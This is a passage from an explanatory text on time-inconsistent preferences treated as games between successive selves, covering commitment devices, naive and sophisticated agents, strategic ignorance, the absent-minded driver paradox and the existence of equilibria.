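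Once self 1 has continued, self 2 keeps the benefit of self 1's trust even if it doesn't wait. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle has the same feature. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness, but the money arrives before the time to drink it, and nobody has to drink it to be paid. Gauthier and McClennen accept that it is rational to form the intention and then drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that those who find drinking the toxin absurd count this implication against Gauthier's and McClennen's views.

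Someone can use the game to predict behaviour without settling what is rational. If a person keeps plans because breaking one feels bad, the modeller can add this feeling to the rewards, since it is part of what the person cares about. In the three-step example, self 2 waits if breaking the plan lowers its reward at step 2 by more than one unit, just as with a fine. The modeller can also add symbolic value, which Robert Nozick suggested an act can have. For example, a dieter may refuse one extra helping because it stands for overeating in general. The history contains past actions but not past intentions, so if the loss of reward depends on having made a plan, the modeller must also include an action such as "make a plan".

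If self 2 instead waits while still preferring, all things considered, to take the 3, the game no longer describes it. A modeller can drop the requirement of subgame perfection, but then needs another rule that predicts when the agent will be resolute. "It keeps its plans" is not enough, because people keep some and abandon others. (In a game without a last step, a self may also keep a plan because breaking it would change how later selves behave. This needs no resolve.)

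### Self-control at a price

*Modeling internal commitment mechanisms and self-control* (Benhabib and Bisin, 2005) proposes such a rule. Benhabib and Bisin complain that economists who use games between selves implicitly assume that people have no self-control, which the experimental evidence does not justify. Psychologists designed the experiments on discounting to reveal spontaneous preferences, and deliberately avoided situations in which people would exercise self-control. The results may therefore describe a temptation accurately without showing how often people give in to it.

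In their model, a person has a goal, which is to consume c\* now and leave the rest of an amount w for the next period. An automatic process favours a larger immediate amount c′. A second, controlled process keeps the goal in mind, but this takes attention, at a cost b. The person keeps to the goal if

U(c\*) − U(c′) + δ[U(w − c\*) − U(w − c′)] > b,

where U is utility and δ is an ordinary discount factor. The left-hand side is the regret that the person would feel after giving in.

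With log utility, δ = 1 and w = 1, the goal is to consume half now. Giving in to a temptation to consume two-thirds would cause a regret of about 0.118, while giving in to a temptation to consume 0.55 would cause a regret of about 0.010. If b is 0.05, the person resists the larger temptation and gives in to the smaller one. A game between selves with quasi-hyperbolic weights has no such threshold, because each self does what it prefers.

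Benhabib and Bisin derive further predictions for a person who saves over a lifetime. When temptations are larger, the person exercises self-control more often but sets less ambitious saving goals. Someone distracted by other tasks exercises self-control less often and also sets less ambitious goals. As support, they cite evidence that spending responds much less to large windfalls than to small ones, and that people tend not to spend or borrow against the value of their homes. Both patterns could have other explanations. They take the proposed mechanism from research on how people override automatic responses, for example when naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. When they published the model, nobody had used brain imaging to test whether the same mechanism controls choices about delayed rewards.

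A modeller can still answer the objection that the game leaves no room for willpower by treating self-control as a commitment device that the person always carries, where b is what the person gives up to use it. If b is zero, the person always keeps to the goal, but if b is very large, the person can do so only with the help of external devices. The size of b is an empirical question. People's willingness to pay for external devices gives some indirect evidence about it, since a person whose b was zero would have no reason to buy them.

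### Do people want to be bound?

Strotz relied on anecdotes, but economists have since offered people commitment devices and recorded who accepted. The popularity of these devices in field and laboratory studies leads He and Zhou, who cite a 2010 review by Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, to infer that some people do look for ways to precommit.

Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch published an early test in 2002. Ninety-nine professionals in two sections of an executive course at MIT each had to write three papers. The teacher set evenly spaced deadlines for one section. Students in the other set their own, and lost one per cent of the grade for each day a paper was late. A student without self-control problems should have chosen the last possible day for all three papers, because handing one in early was always allowed. Most students chose earlier dates, even though they risked penalties by doing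 so. They still got lower grades than the section with evenly spaced deadlines.

The students had not been assigned to the sections at random, so Ariely and Wertenbroch ran a second experiment in which 60 people proofread three texts. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who set their own deadlines found fewer, and those with a single final deadline found the fewest. People wanted binding deadlines and benefited from them, but they did not choose the ones that would have helped most. A fully sophisticated agent that cared only about performance would have chosen those deadlines, though one that also valued flexibility, as Strotz suggested, might not have.

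In a study published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to test demand for a savings account that blocked withdrawals until the customer reached a chosen date or amount. The account paid no extra interest, so the restriction was its only special feature. They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Of these, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the near future than about the distant future were more likely to accept. After a year, average savings balances in the group offered the account, including those who declined it, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

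These results are hard to explain if everyone has time-consistent preferences or effortless self-control. The 72 per cent who declined are harder to interpret, because they may have had no conflict between selves, failed to foresee one, controlled themselves without help or wanted access to their money in an emergency.

Accepting a commitment contract can also be ambiguous evidence of present bias. Mariana Carrera and colleagues reported in 2022 on an experiment that offered 1,248 gym members contracts with a penalty for missing a target and no financial gain for meeting it. Many accepted contracts to visit the gym more often, and these contracts increased their visits. But about half of these people also accepted a contract to visit less often, which someone who exercises too little because of present bias has no reason to want. Carrera and colleagues attribute part of the demand to people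 misjudging what the contracts were worth to them.

They also found little relation between accepting a contract and separate measures of present bias or awareness of it. Information that made members more aware of their time inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. In the three-step example, by contrast, only a self 1 that foresees self 2's choice will pay for the device. Accepting a restriction therefore does not by itself show that a person is sophisticated, and an estimate of β from the price the person paid may partly measure a mistake about the contract.

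## What each self is assumed to know

A self that cannot bind its successors has to predict them. In the three-step example, self 1 stops only because it knows that self 2 would take the 3. The sophisticated policy requires each self to know

- the environment, meaning the reward for every action at every history and the probability of every observation
- the history so far
- the discount vector of every later self
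- that later selves know all this too, expect the same of their own successors, and will choose their best action.

The last self needs to know only its own discount vector. The self before it also needs to know the last self's vector. The self before that needs to know both later vectors as well as its own, and what its successor believes about the last self. If a later self faces a tie, earlier selves must also know how that self will break it. No self needs to know the vectors of earlier selves, because their actions are already in the history.

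Lattimore and Hutter recommend the equilibrium policy only tentatively, for an agent that knows it is time-inconsistent and "knows exactly how".

Uncertainty about the environment is the easiest kind of ignorance to allow for. An agent that is unsure which of several environments it faces can average them, weighting each by its probability given the history. If environments are allowed to have random rewards, this average is also an environment, and the selves can play the game in it. The selves must all start from the same probabilities, though, or they may disagree even with a consistent discount matrix.

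### Naivety as a false belief

A naive self also makes its best choice given what it expects later selves to do, but it wrongly expects them to share its discount vector. A model of a naive agent therefore needs a solution concept that allows for incorrect beliefs, as the lecture slides *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) note. In 1999, O'Donoghue and Rabin supplied one, the *perception-perfect strategy*, in which each self takes the action that is best by its own weights, given its expectations about later selves, whether or not those expectations are correct.

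In the main example in "Doing It Now or Later", a person must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever the person writes it. The person discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so on any Saturday, a film in a later week counts for half its value.

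The naive person compares missing this week's film with missing next week's. The comparisons are 3 against 2.5, then 5 against 4, then 8 against 6.5, so they wait each time and miss the best film. The sophisticated person knows they would wait in week 3, so in week 2 they compare 5 with half of 13 and write the report. They can wait in week 1 because they know they will write it in week 2.

A false belief can also help. Suppose the person instead has a coupon for just one of the four films. The naive person plans to wait for the film worth 13, but gives in in week 3 and sees the one worth 8. The sophisticated person knows they would do the same in week 3, so in week 2 they would see the film worth 5 rather than wait for half of 8. They know this in week 1 too, so they see the film worth 3 rather than wait for half of 5.

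Foresight can even make a present-biased person act earlier than someone without present bias. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The later reward is 12 if they write it on Friday and 18 if they write it on Saturday or Sunday. Writing it means missing sport worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday or 13 on Sunday. Without present bias, they would write it on Saturday. With β = 0.5 and full foresight, they write it on Friday, because they know that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday.

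A self can know the later selves' discount vectors and still mispredict their behaviour if it is wrong about what they know. In the four Saturdays example, suppose self 1 correctly believes that β is 0.5 for every self but wrongly believes that self 2 is sophisticated. Self 1 waits, expecting self 2 to write the report. If self 2 and self 3 are naive, they wait too, and the person misses the film worth 13, at a cost of 6.5 to self 1. If self 1 had known they were naive, it would have written the report immediately, at a cost of 3.

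### Partial naivety

People may know they are present-biased without knowing how much. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, represent this with a second number, β̂, the β that a person expects all their later selves to have. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β, a fully naive person has β̂ = 1, and a *partially naive* person has a β̂ between β and 1.

The person must also predict the behaviour that selves with β̂ would choose, and must make the same prediction about a given date whenever they think about it. They expect their later selves to keep believing in β̂, which O'Donoghue and Rabin call complete naivety about one's own naivety.

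To solve such a model, the modeller first uses backward induction to find what selves with β̂ would do. Each actual self then chooses its best action by its true β, assuming that its successors will follow that predicted policy. If selves hold different beliefs, the modeller has to repeat the backward induction for each belief.

Applying this to the four Saturdays, with a true β of 0.5, gives an uneven result:

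| β̂ | If self 1 waits, it expects the report in | The person writes it in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.615 | week 2 | week 2 |
| 0.615 to 0.625 | week 3 | week 1 |
| 0.625 to 1 | week 2 | week 4 |

In the narrow middle range, self 1 thinks that self 2 would wait and self 3 would write the report. Self 1 counts missing the film in week 3 as a loss of 4, so it writes the report immediately. Better self-knowledge therefore does not always mean less delay. Someone with β̂ = 0.63, who foresees most of their present bias, behaves like someone who foresees none.

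O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that for any error in β̂, however small, there is some task worth doing that the person will put off forever. In any particular environment, a small enough error does not cause this. Their model has no last step, but a finite example shows the mechanism. In this example, β = 0.9, δ = 1, and a task takes 100 units of effort on the day the person does it and brings a benefit of 10 on each remaining day of a 100-day period. By today's weights, delaying by one day is slightly better than acting now, because 0.9 × (100 + 10) = 99 is less than 100. Delaying by two days is worse than acting now.

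A sophisticated person does the task on the first day because they know that if they wait, they won't be willing to do it until two days later. Someone with β̂ = 0.91 thinks tomorrow's self will do it immediately, because 0.91 × 110 is slightly more than 100. They wait, make the same mistake each day, and never do the task, so an error of 0.01 in β̂ loses them a net benefit of 900.

More options can make this worse. If the only task available is a quick version that costs 40 and brings 8 a day, the same person does it immediately. If the thorough version is also available, they plan to do that one tomorrow, put it off for 67 days, and then settle for the quick one. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that employees may behave like this when a pension plan offers several investments instead of one. The economist Asheim also concludes, using a criterion based on Pareto dominance, that partial naivety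 reduces welfare in the case of procrastination.

After 67 days of delay, the person in this example ought to suspect that β̂ is wrong. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that people learn in this way, but suspect that they learn slowly and do not apply the lesson to new situations. The model does not allow for such learning. Because the person is certain of β̂, they assign zero probability to what they then observe, and Bayes' rule does not say how to revise a belief after a zero-probability event.

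### Uncertain future vectors

A self that is unsure how its successors discount can assign a probability to each possible discount vector. In the three-step example, let q be the probability that self 2 ranks its options as self 1 does, and so waits. Self 1 cares only about what self 2 will do, not why, so the calculation is the same as when chance could make the 3 unavailable. Continuing is again worth 5 + 4q, so self 1 continues only if q is more than three-quarters.

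When a self's weight vector is uncertain, the modeller must solve for the behaviour under each possible vector and then average the values of the outcomes. Averaging the vectors first gives wrong answers. Suppose self 2's weights on steps 2 and 3 are equally likely to be (3, 1) or (1, 2). A self with the average weights, (2, 1.5), would wait, so continuing appears to be worth 9. But self 2 waits only half the time, so continuing is worth 7 and self 1 should stop. The average also depends on the arbitrary scale of each vector. Writing (3, 1) as (30, 10) leaves self 2's behaviour unchanged, but a self with the new average would take the 3.

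Self 1 would gain from knowing which vector self 2 will have. At q = 0.75, it gets 8 on average whether it stops or continues. With that knowledge, it would continue only when self 2 was going to wait, and would get 8.75 on average.

An agent can also learn from experience how likely it is to wait, but only if it sometimes continues. Suppose someone faces the three-step problem repeatedly, and thinks it equally likely that they wait 90 per cent of the time or 50 per cent of the time. Then q is 0.7, and they stop. Stopping leaves self 2 nothing to decide, so they learn nothing and will stop again next time, even if they would in fact wait 90 per cent of the time. If they had continued once and then waited, q would have risen to about 0.757, just enough to make continuing worthwhile.

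This kind of learning also gives a self a reason to resist temptation. In a 2004 model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, people cannot fully remember how strong past temptations felt, so they judge their willpower by what they did. Giving in today would lower their later confidence in their willpower, and this can be enough to make them resist.

The selves can agree even when future discount factors are uncertain. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026), a borrower draws a new discount factor every period. Before the draw, the borrower already accepts that the factor should govern the trade-off between that period and the next. Every self therefore applies the same factor between the same two dates once it is drawn. The condition for time-consistency holds for every possible sequence of draws, so the model needs only one player.

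The borrower may still overestimate the chance of being patient. In the limiting case where the borrower is certain of being patient but never is, the model has the same preferences and beliefs as an existing model of a fully naive quasi-hyperbolic borrower. Otherwise, the borrower assigns some probability to impatience, so an impatient draw would not discredit the whole model.

In the three-step example, the two interpretations predict the same choice between stopping and continuing. Suppose self 1 accepts whatever factor chance selects between steps 2 and 3, either 2 or one-third. Continuing is still worth 5 + 4q, because self 2 takes the 3 when the factor is low, and self 1 values that outcome at 5 under either interpretation. But self 1 no longer wants to bind self 2. Forcing self 2 to wait would be worth 9 when the factor is 2 and only 4 when it is one-third, or 4 + 5q on average, which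 is less than 5 + 4q whenever q is below 1. If the selves disagree, binding is always worth 9 to self 1. A modeller choosing between the interpretations therefore has to ask whether the earlier self would approve of the later self's choice.

### When a self prefers not to know

Free information can never hurt a single agent with consistent preferences, because the agent can ignore it. But a self in the game cannot make its successors ignore what it learns. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) study someone who repeatedly decides whether to consume a good that may harm their future welfare, and who can find out for free how harmful it is. They show that this person may stop learning before knowing the answer.

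For example, let β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and suppose that consuming the good gives an immediate pleasure of 1 and causes harm at the next step. The harm is either 1.5 or 4.5, with equal probability, and a free test can reveal which. Without the test, a self expects a harm of 3, which it counts as 1.5, so it abstains. If the test shows the smaller harm, the self counts it as 0.75 and consumes, for a gain of 0.25.

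Earlier selves disapprove because both the pleasure and the harm are in their future, which makes each later act of consumption worth 0.5 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.25 to them. If self 1 takes the test and finds the smaller harm, it gains 0.25 from its own consumption but loses 0.25 for each later self that consumes. If it finds the larger harm, everyone abstains, as they would have without the test. Self 1 therefore refuses the test when no other self can take it and at least two later selves face the same choice. If the smaller harm were 0.5 instead of 1.5, all the selves would approve of consuming when the harm was the smaller one, and self 1 would take the test.

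Suppose instead that every self can take the test. The last self will take it, because it has no successors. The self before it then gains nothing by staying ignorant, so it takes the test too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier self, back to self 1. In a life with no last step (and δ slightly below 1, to keep the sums finite), there can be equilibria in which each self refuses the test because taking it would inform all later selves. In another equilibrium everyone learns, because a self that expects its successor to take the test has no reason to refuse it. According to Carrillo and Mariotti, every self in their model prefers the equilibria with ignorance to the one with complete learning.

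People do turn down free information, though not always to discipline themselves. *Strategic Self-Ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58 per cent of subjects chose to ignore free information about calories, and this led those at risk to eat significantly more. The paper suggests that knowing about the calories would have made people feel guilty about eating them. Ignorance gave these subjects an excuse to indulge, whereas in Carrillo and Mariotti's model it helps people abstain. A modeller must therefore also look at what people do after they avoid information.

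### Forgetting

The game also assumes that every self sees the whole history. If selves forget, they can end up with a worse outcome even when they all have the same preferences. Suppose self 1 chooses left or right, and self 2 then chooses left or right without remembering what self 1 did. Each gets 2 if both choose right, 1 if both choose left, and nothing otherwise. If self 2 could remember, it would match self 1, so self 1 would choose right. Because self 2 can't, both choosing left is also an equilibrium, since neither self gains by changing alone.

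Subgame perfection cannot exclude this equilibrium. Self 2 doesn't know which history it is at, so no separate subgame starts there. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) give an example of this kind in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. They also describe a more serious problem, in which the agent forgets whether it has already made the choice it now faces.

A driver in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to stay at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other. Both exits therefore belong to one information set, and he cannot plan to act differently at each.

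If he continues with probability p at each exit, the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The driver's expected payoff is largest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Always continuing yields only 1, so the driver gains by randomising, whereas an agent with perfect memory never gains by doing so.

Now the driver reaches an exit. Over many journeys with p = 2/3, he would pass the first exit every time and reach the second on two-thirds of the journeys, so he gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. If he thinks he is choosing p for both exits, his expected payoff is

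(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p),

which is largest at p = 1/3. He now wants to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he always knew that he would reach an exit. The only plan he would not want to change in this way is p = 4/9. From the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, less than the original 4/3.

The conflict disappears if he thinks he is choosing only at this exit and takes his behaviour at the other one as given. Exiting now is worth (2/5) × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, so its expected value is (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. *absentminded driver*, a post on the forum LessWrong, generalises this calculation to any planned probability q of continuing. The advantage of continuing over exiting is (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), which is zero only at q = 2/3.

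Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, defend this second approach and conclude that there is no paradox. A driver at one exit, they argue, can determine what he does only there. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, they repeat that the decision that is optimal when planning is also optimal when acting. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that this is a plausible assumption but not the only one. They ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when he will be in identical circumstances at the next exit. (Each of their two papers has a misprint that swaps exiting and continuing. The correct probabilities of exiting are 1/3 for the original plan and 5/9 for the alternative.)

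In the game between selves, assigning one player to each step no longer defines the players' choices. The equilibrium condition compares a policy with others that differ only in self k's actions. The driver has no such alternatives, because any policy that changes what he does at the first exit also changes what he does at the second.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that modellers should never put two decisions on the same path into one information set. He replaces the driver with two agents, each equally likely to reach an exit first, who take each other's behaviour as given. In their only symmetric equilibrium, each exits with probability 1/3, but there is also an equilibrium in which one always exits and the other always continues. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this second equilibrium is worth 2 on average, more than the driver can achieve,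 because he cannot tell which agent he is.

A modeller can avoid these difficulties by letting the agent observe the current step number, even if it forgets everything else. If the agent cannot know the step, the modeller has to specify whether a self controls one visit to an information set or all of them.

### How well people predict themselves

In a 2006 paper, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier used the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs to compare what members paid for with what they used. Members who chose a monthly contract costing over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. In a separate small survey, gym members expected to go about 9.5 times a month, more than twice the actual rate. Members who cancelled a monthly contract typically did so more than two months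 after their last visit.

These members seem to have overestimated how much they would exercise, but the reason is less clear. DellaVigna and Malmendier suggest they may have been overconfident either about their self-control or about how efficiently they would get things done, including cancelling. Only overconfidence about self-control is naivety in the sense of a false belief about later discount vectors.

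Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin separated predictions from choices more clearly in an experiment published in 2019. About 100 students did tedious transcription tasks for money over several weeks. They chose how many tasks to do at different rates of pay, either for the same day or for a later date. They also predicted how many they would choose when a later date arrived, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The students chose fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which implied a β of about 0.83, but their predictions implied a β̂ close to 1, meaning that they were almost entirely unaware of their present bias.

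Carrera and colleagues found more awareness in their gym experiment, which also tested commitment contracts. They estimated β at about 0.55 and β̂ at about 0.84, so members anticipated roughly a third of their present bias.

Experienced payday borrowers were better still at predicting their own behaviour. In a study published in 2022, Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked customers of a large American payday lender how likely they were to borrow again within eight weeks. The average answer was 70 per cent, and 74 per cent of a comparison group borrowed again in that time. The quarter of borrowers with the least experience were too optimistic, while the rest were right on average. The 103 experts consulted for the study had expected borrowers to be far too optimistic. Borrowers' willingness to give up money for an incentive to stay out of debt also implied that they knew they were time-inconsistent.

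Familiarity with the task may explain much of the difference. Payday borrowers repeatedly face the same decision and soon see the result, while the students were predicting their choices in an unfamiliar job. But the borrowing study compared different people, so it does not prove that experience taught anyone to predict better. Predictions can also be right on average even if individuals make large errors in both directions. When modelling human behaviour, it is therefore safer to solve the game for several values of β̂ and to assume full sophistication only for familiar, repeated choices.

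For an artificial agent, what each self knows about the others' discounting is a design choice, because the designer can store the whole discount matrix where every self can read it. An example from Lattimore and Hutter shows that this choice can greatly affect behaviour. At each step t, an agent that values only rewards at the current step and the next can collect a reward of t/(t + 1) or wait. If it assumes that its later selves will carry out its plan, it waits forever, because the next step always offers a slightly larger reward. If its selves know the matrix and play an equilibrium, it collects either 1/2 at the first step or 2/3 at the second. The designer must also ensure that later selves use the same matrix and the same method of solving the game, since a self that correctly predicts its successors' discount weights can still mispredict their actions if they are naive.

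## Games with no last step: existence and choice of equilibrium

Backward induction starts with the last self, so it has no starting point in a game without one. Many models have no last self, because a program may run indefinitely and a person does not know which day will be their last. A modeller can still test whether a given policy is an equilibrium, because the condition applies to each self separately. But it is no longer obvious that an equilibrium exists or that there is only one.

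### Cutting the game short

Lattimore and Hutter proved that under their assumptions at least one equilibrium always exists. Their proof solves a series of finite games and takes a limit:

1. For each step T, change the environment so that every reward after T is zero. Choices after T then make no difference, and backward induction from T gives an equilibrium. Call it π(T).
2. There are finitely many actions and observations, so there are finitely many ways to act during the first n steps. Infinitely many of the policies π(T) must therefore agree about step 1. Infinitely many of those must also agree about step 2, and so on. Let π be the policy assembled from these agreements. For every n, infinitely many of the π(T) act exactly like π up to step n.
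3. Suppose self k could gain an amount g at some history by departing from π. Choose n so large that all rewards after step n are worth less than g/2 to self k, whatever the agent does. Then choose a later T for which π(T) acts like π up to step n. In the game that ends at T, the same departure would still be profitable, because rewards after step n can reduce the value of departing by less than g/2 and increase the value of not departing by less than g/2. But π(T) is an equilibrium of that game, so no departure can be profitable. The gain g therefore cannot exist.

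The third part of the proof works only if distant rewards eventually stop mattering, which Lattimore and Hutter ensure by assuming that the remaining discounted reward tends to zero. Among the common kinds of discounting, only hyperbolic weights might violate this assumption, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Lattimore and Hutter therefore raise these weights to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite.

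Without the assumption, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose an agent can stop at any step t and collect t/(t + 1), after which there are no more rewards, and every self gives every step a weight of 1. If a later self is going to stop, waiting for it yields more than stopping now, so a self stops only if no later self would. But then the next self would get nothing by waiting, so it would stop. Therefore no self can stop in equilibrium. Yet if none ever does, self 1 gets nothing and would rather stop. The selves agree completely about what matters, but there is no equilibrium because there is no best time to stop and their weights don't reduce the value of later rewards.

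### Waiting for a slightly better reward

In Lattimore and Hutter's example from earlier, each self weights the present step and the next one equally and ignores all later steps. A naive agent then waits forever and gets nothing.

A sophisticated self t gets t/(t + 1) by stopping. If it waits, it gets (t + 1)/(t + 2) if the next self stops, and nothing if the next self waits too, because it gives no weight to anything later. So each self stops exactly when its successor would wait, and stopping and waiting must alternate. There are two ways to do this:

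| Selves who stop | What the agent collects | Value to self 1 | Value to self 2, from step 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, … | 1/2 at step 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 6, … | 2/3 at step 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

These are the only deterministic equilibria. In both, every self strictly prefers its own action, so the multiplicity does not come from ties.

Solving finite versions of the game gives both equilibria in turn. If rewards end after step T, self T stops because it has nothing to wait for. Self T − 1 therefore waits, self T − 2 stops, and so on back to self 1, so the selves that stop are at odd steps when T is odd and at even steps when T is even. With 99 steps the agent takes 1/2 immediately, and with 100 it takes 2/3 at step 2. The answer keeps switching however long the horizon is. The proof of existence avoids this by selecting policies that agree, such as those for odd T. Any long finite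 model is worth solving for at least two neighbouring horizons to see whether the early actions depend on where the model ends.

Selves who can randomise have further equilibria. Self t is indifferent between stopping and continuing if its successor stops with probability p, where p(t + 1)/(t + 2) = t/(t + 1). This gives an equilibrium in which every self t from step 2 onwards stops with probability 1 − 1/t², so self 2 stops with probability 3/4 and self 3 with probability 8/9. Self 1 is also indifferent, so it may stop with any probability. Its expected payoff is 1/2, no more than in the worse of the two deterministic equilibria. The randomising can also begin at a later step, after earlier selves alternate between stopping and continuing.

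### Choosing from a continuum

The existence proof also depends on each self having finitely many actions. In the three-step example, suppose that when self 1 continues, it can also set a fine f of any size from 0 to 2 that self 2 must pay at step 2 if it takes the 3. Setting the fine reduces self 1's first reward by 0.2f units. As calculated earlier, self 2 takes the 3 if f is below 1, waits if f is above 1, and is indifferent if f equals 1.

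When self 2 waits, continuing with a fine of f is worth 9 − 0.4f to self 1, so continuing with a fine just above 1 is worth almost 8.6, compared with 8 for stopping. If self 2 takes the 3 when it is indifferent, self 1 has no best action, because for any fine above 1, a slightly smaller one that is still above 1 is better. If self 2 waits when it is indifferent, a fine of exactly 1 is best. So even in this three-step game, whether self 1 has a best action depends on how self 2 breaks ties.

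Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari showed in 1973 that the consistent plan Strotz and Pollak had looked for may not exist. Steven Goldman responded in *Consistent Plans* (1980) with sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (2005), Gul and Pesendorfer built on Peleg and Yaari's example to show that Strotz's model may still not be well defined when there are infinitely many choices. They proposed an approximation that is always well defined and that no observed choices could distinguish from Strotz's model.

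A tie is easy to break in favour of one earlier self, but several earlier selves may want it broken in different ways, and a later self that looks only at its current situation cannot satisfy them all. Bernheim and Ray studied plans in which past decisions matter only through their effect on the current state, such as the amount of capital left. Such plans do not exist in general, but they do exist in finite-horizon problems if production is suitably uncertain. To see why uncertainty can help, suppose the actual fine is f plus a small random amount, which self 2 learns before it moves. The probability that self 2 waits then rises smoothly with f instead of jumping at 1, so some value of f is best for self 1.

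Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2022), in *Time-consistent equilibria in dynamic models with recursive payoffs and behavioral discounting*, obtain similar results for saving problems with no last step. With quasi-hyperbolic weights, there is an equilibrium in which saving depends only on current wealth, whether or not the return on savings is random. For sliding weights in general, they prove this only if the return is random enough that no single level of future wealth has a positive probability. They note counterexamples without such uncertainty.

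Quasi-hyperbolic weights are easier to handle because all earlier selves want ties broken in the same way. Suppose a present-biased self is indifferent between saving more and saving less. Saving more reduces its consumption now, which it counts at full weight, and brings later benefits, which it scales down by β. Earlier selves apply β to both the loss and the benefits, so they all prefer the larger saving. Balbus and his co-authors construct their equilibrium by breaking every tie in favour of saving more.

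### Policies that ignore the date

In the waiting example, the selves act differently at different steps, as one might expect when the reward grows. If the situation is the same at every step, a modeller would like a *stationary* policy, which depends only on the current state of the environment and fits into a finite table even though the game never ends. But Lattimore and Hutter's theorem does not guarantee a stationary equilibrium, and one may not exist without randomising.

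Suppose the agent can stop at any step for a reward of 1, and each self gives a weight of 0.5 to the present step, 1 to the next step and 0 to later ones. Stopping is worth 0.5, and waiting is worth 1 if the next self stops and 0 if it doesn't. Each self would rather wait if every other self stops, and stop if every other self waits, so no deterministic stationary policy is an equilibrium. If every self stops with probability 1/2, waiting is also worth 0.5 and no self gains by changing, which makes this the only stationary equilibrium. There are also two deterministic equilibria in which the selves alternate between stopping and waiting, as in the waiting example.

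A self rarely cares more about the next step than about the present one, but ordinary present bias can cause the same problem. Suppose a task takes 1 unit of effort on the day a person does it and brings a benefit of 10 the next day. The person needs to do it only once and discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9.

| When the person does the task | Value to today's self |
|---|---|
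| Today | −1 + 0.45 × 10 = 3.5 |
| Tomorrow | −0.45 + 0.405 × 10 = 3.6 |
| In two days | −0.405 + 0.3645 × 10 = 3.24 |
| Never | 0 |

Today's self will tolerate a delay of one day but not two, so it waits if tomorrow's self will do the task and otherwise does it today. "Do it if it is still undone" is not an equilibrium, because each self would leave the task to the next. "Never do it" is not one either, because each self would rather do the task today. In the deterministic equilibria, the task is assigned to every second day, so the person finishes it on the first or second day. A self gets a payoff of 3.5 if it does the task and 3.6 if it leaves the task to its successor. In the only stationary equilibrium, each self does the task with probability 7/9, and every self gets 3.5.

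*Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* contains a continuous-time example with the same logic. The agent moves between two states, which we can call poor and rich, and discounts with the average of two exponentials. Staying rich takes effort that is never worthwhile. Leaving the poor state at the full rate takes an effort of 0.875, and lower rates save little effort, so a self either leaves at the full rate or makes no effort to leave. Being rich instead of poor is worth about 0.880 if later selves won't make the effort to leave and about 0.871 if they will. Each self therefore makes the effort only if later selves won't, so no rule that assigns a fixed action to each state is an equilibrium.

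The same paper proves that a stationary equilibrium with randomised actions exists for general discount functions and finitely many states, under some conditions on the actions and the total reward. With deterministic policies, a self's best action can jump when its expectations change slightly. The proof removes these jumps by adding a small bonus for randomness, which gives each self a single best way to randomise that changes smoothly with what it expects from its successors. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some policy is the best response to itself, and a limit of these policies as the bonus shrinks to zero is an equilibrium of the original problem. When the selves agree, randomising has no advantage, because a deterministic policy achieves the same value.

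Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, extend this result to countably many states and unbounded rewards. They motivate randomising by saying that an equilibrium without it may fail to exist even with finitely many states. The examples behind this statement, however, rule out only *stationary* deterministic policies. If the actions are finite too, Lattimore and Hutter's proof gives an equilibrium without randomising. In a Markov decision process it even gives one that depends only on the state and the date, because each finite game has an equilibrium of that form and the limit keeps it. (The examples in *Relaxed Equilibria* have a continuum of actions, so the theorem does not directly apply to them.)

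Making the strategy depend on the date can also replace randomising when the inconsistency does not come from discounting. Christensen and Lindensjö (2018), in *On Finding Equilibrium Stopping Times for Time-Inconsistent Markovian Problems*, consider a person whose preferences depend on their current position. A process moves among four positions in a row: the left end, a, b and the right end. At each step it moves one place left or right with equal probability, until the person stops it or it reaches an end. The self at a assigns a value of 1 to stopping at a, 3 to stopping at b and 0 to reaching either end. The self at b assigns 1 to stopping at b, 4 to reaching the left end and 0 to everything else.

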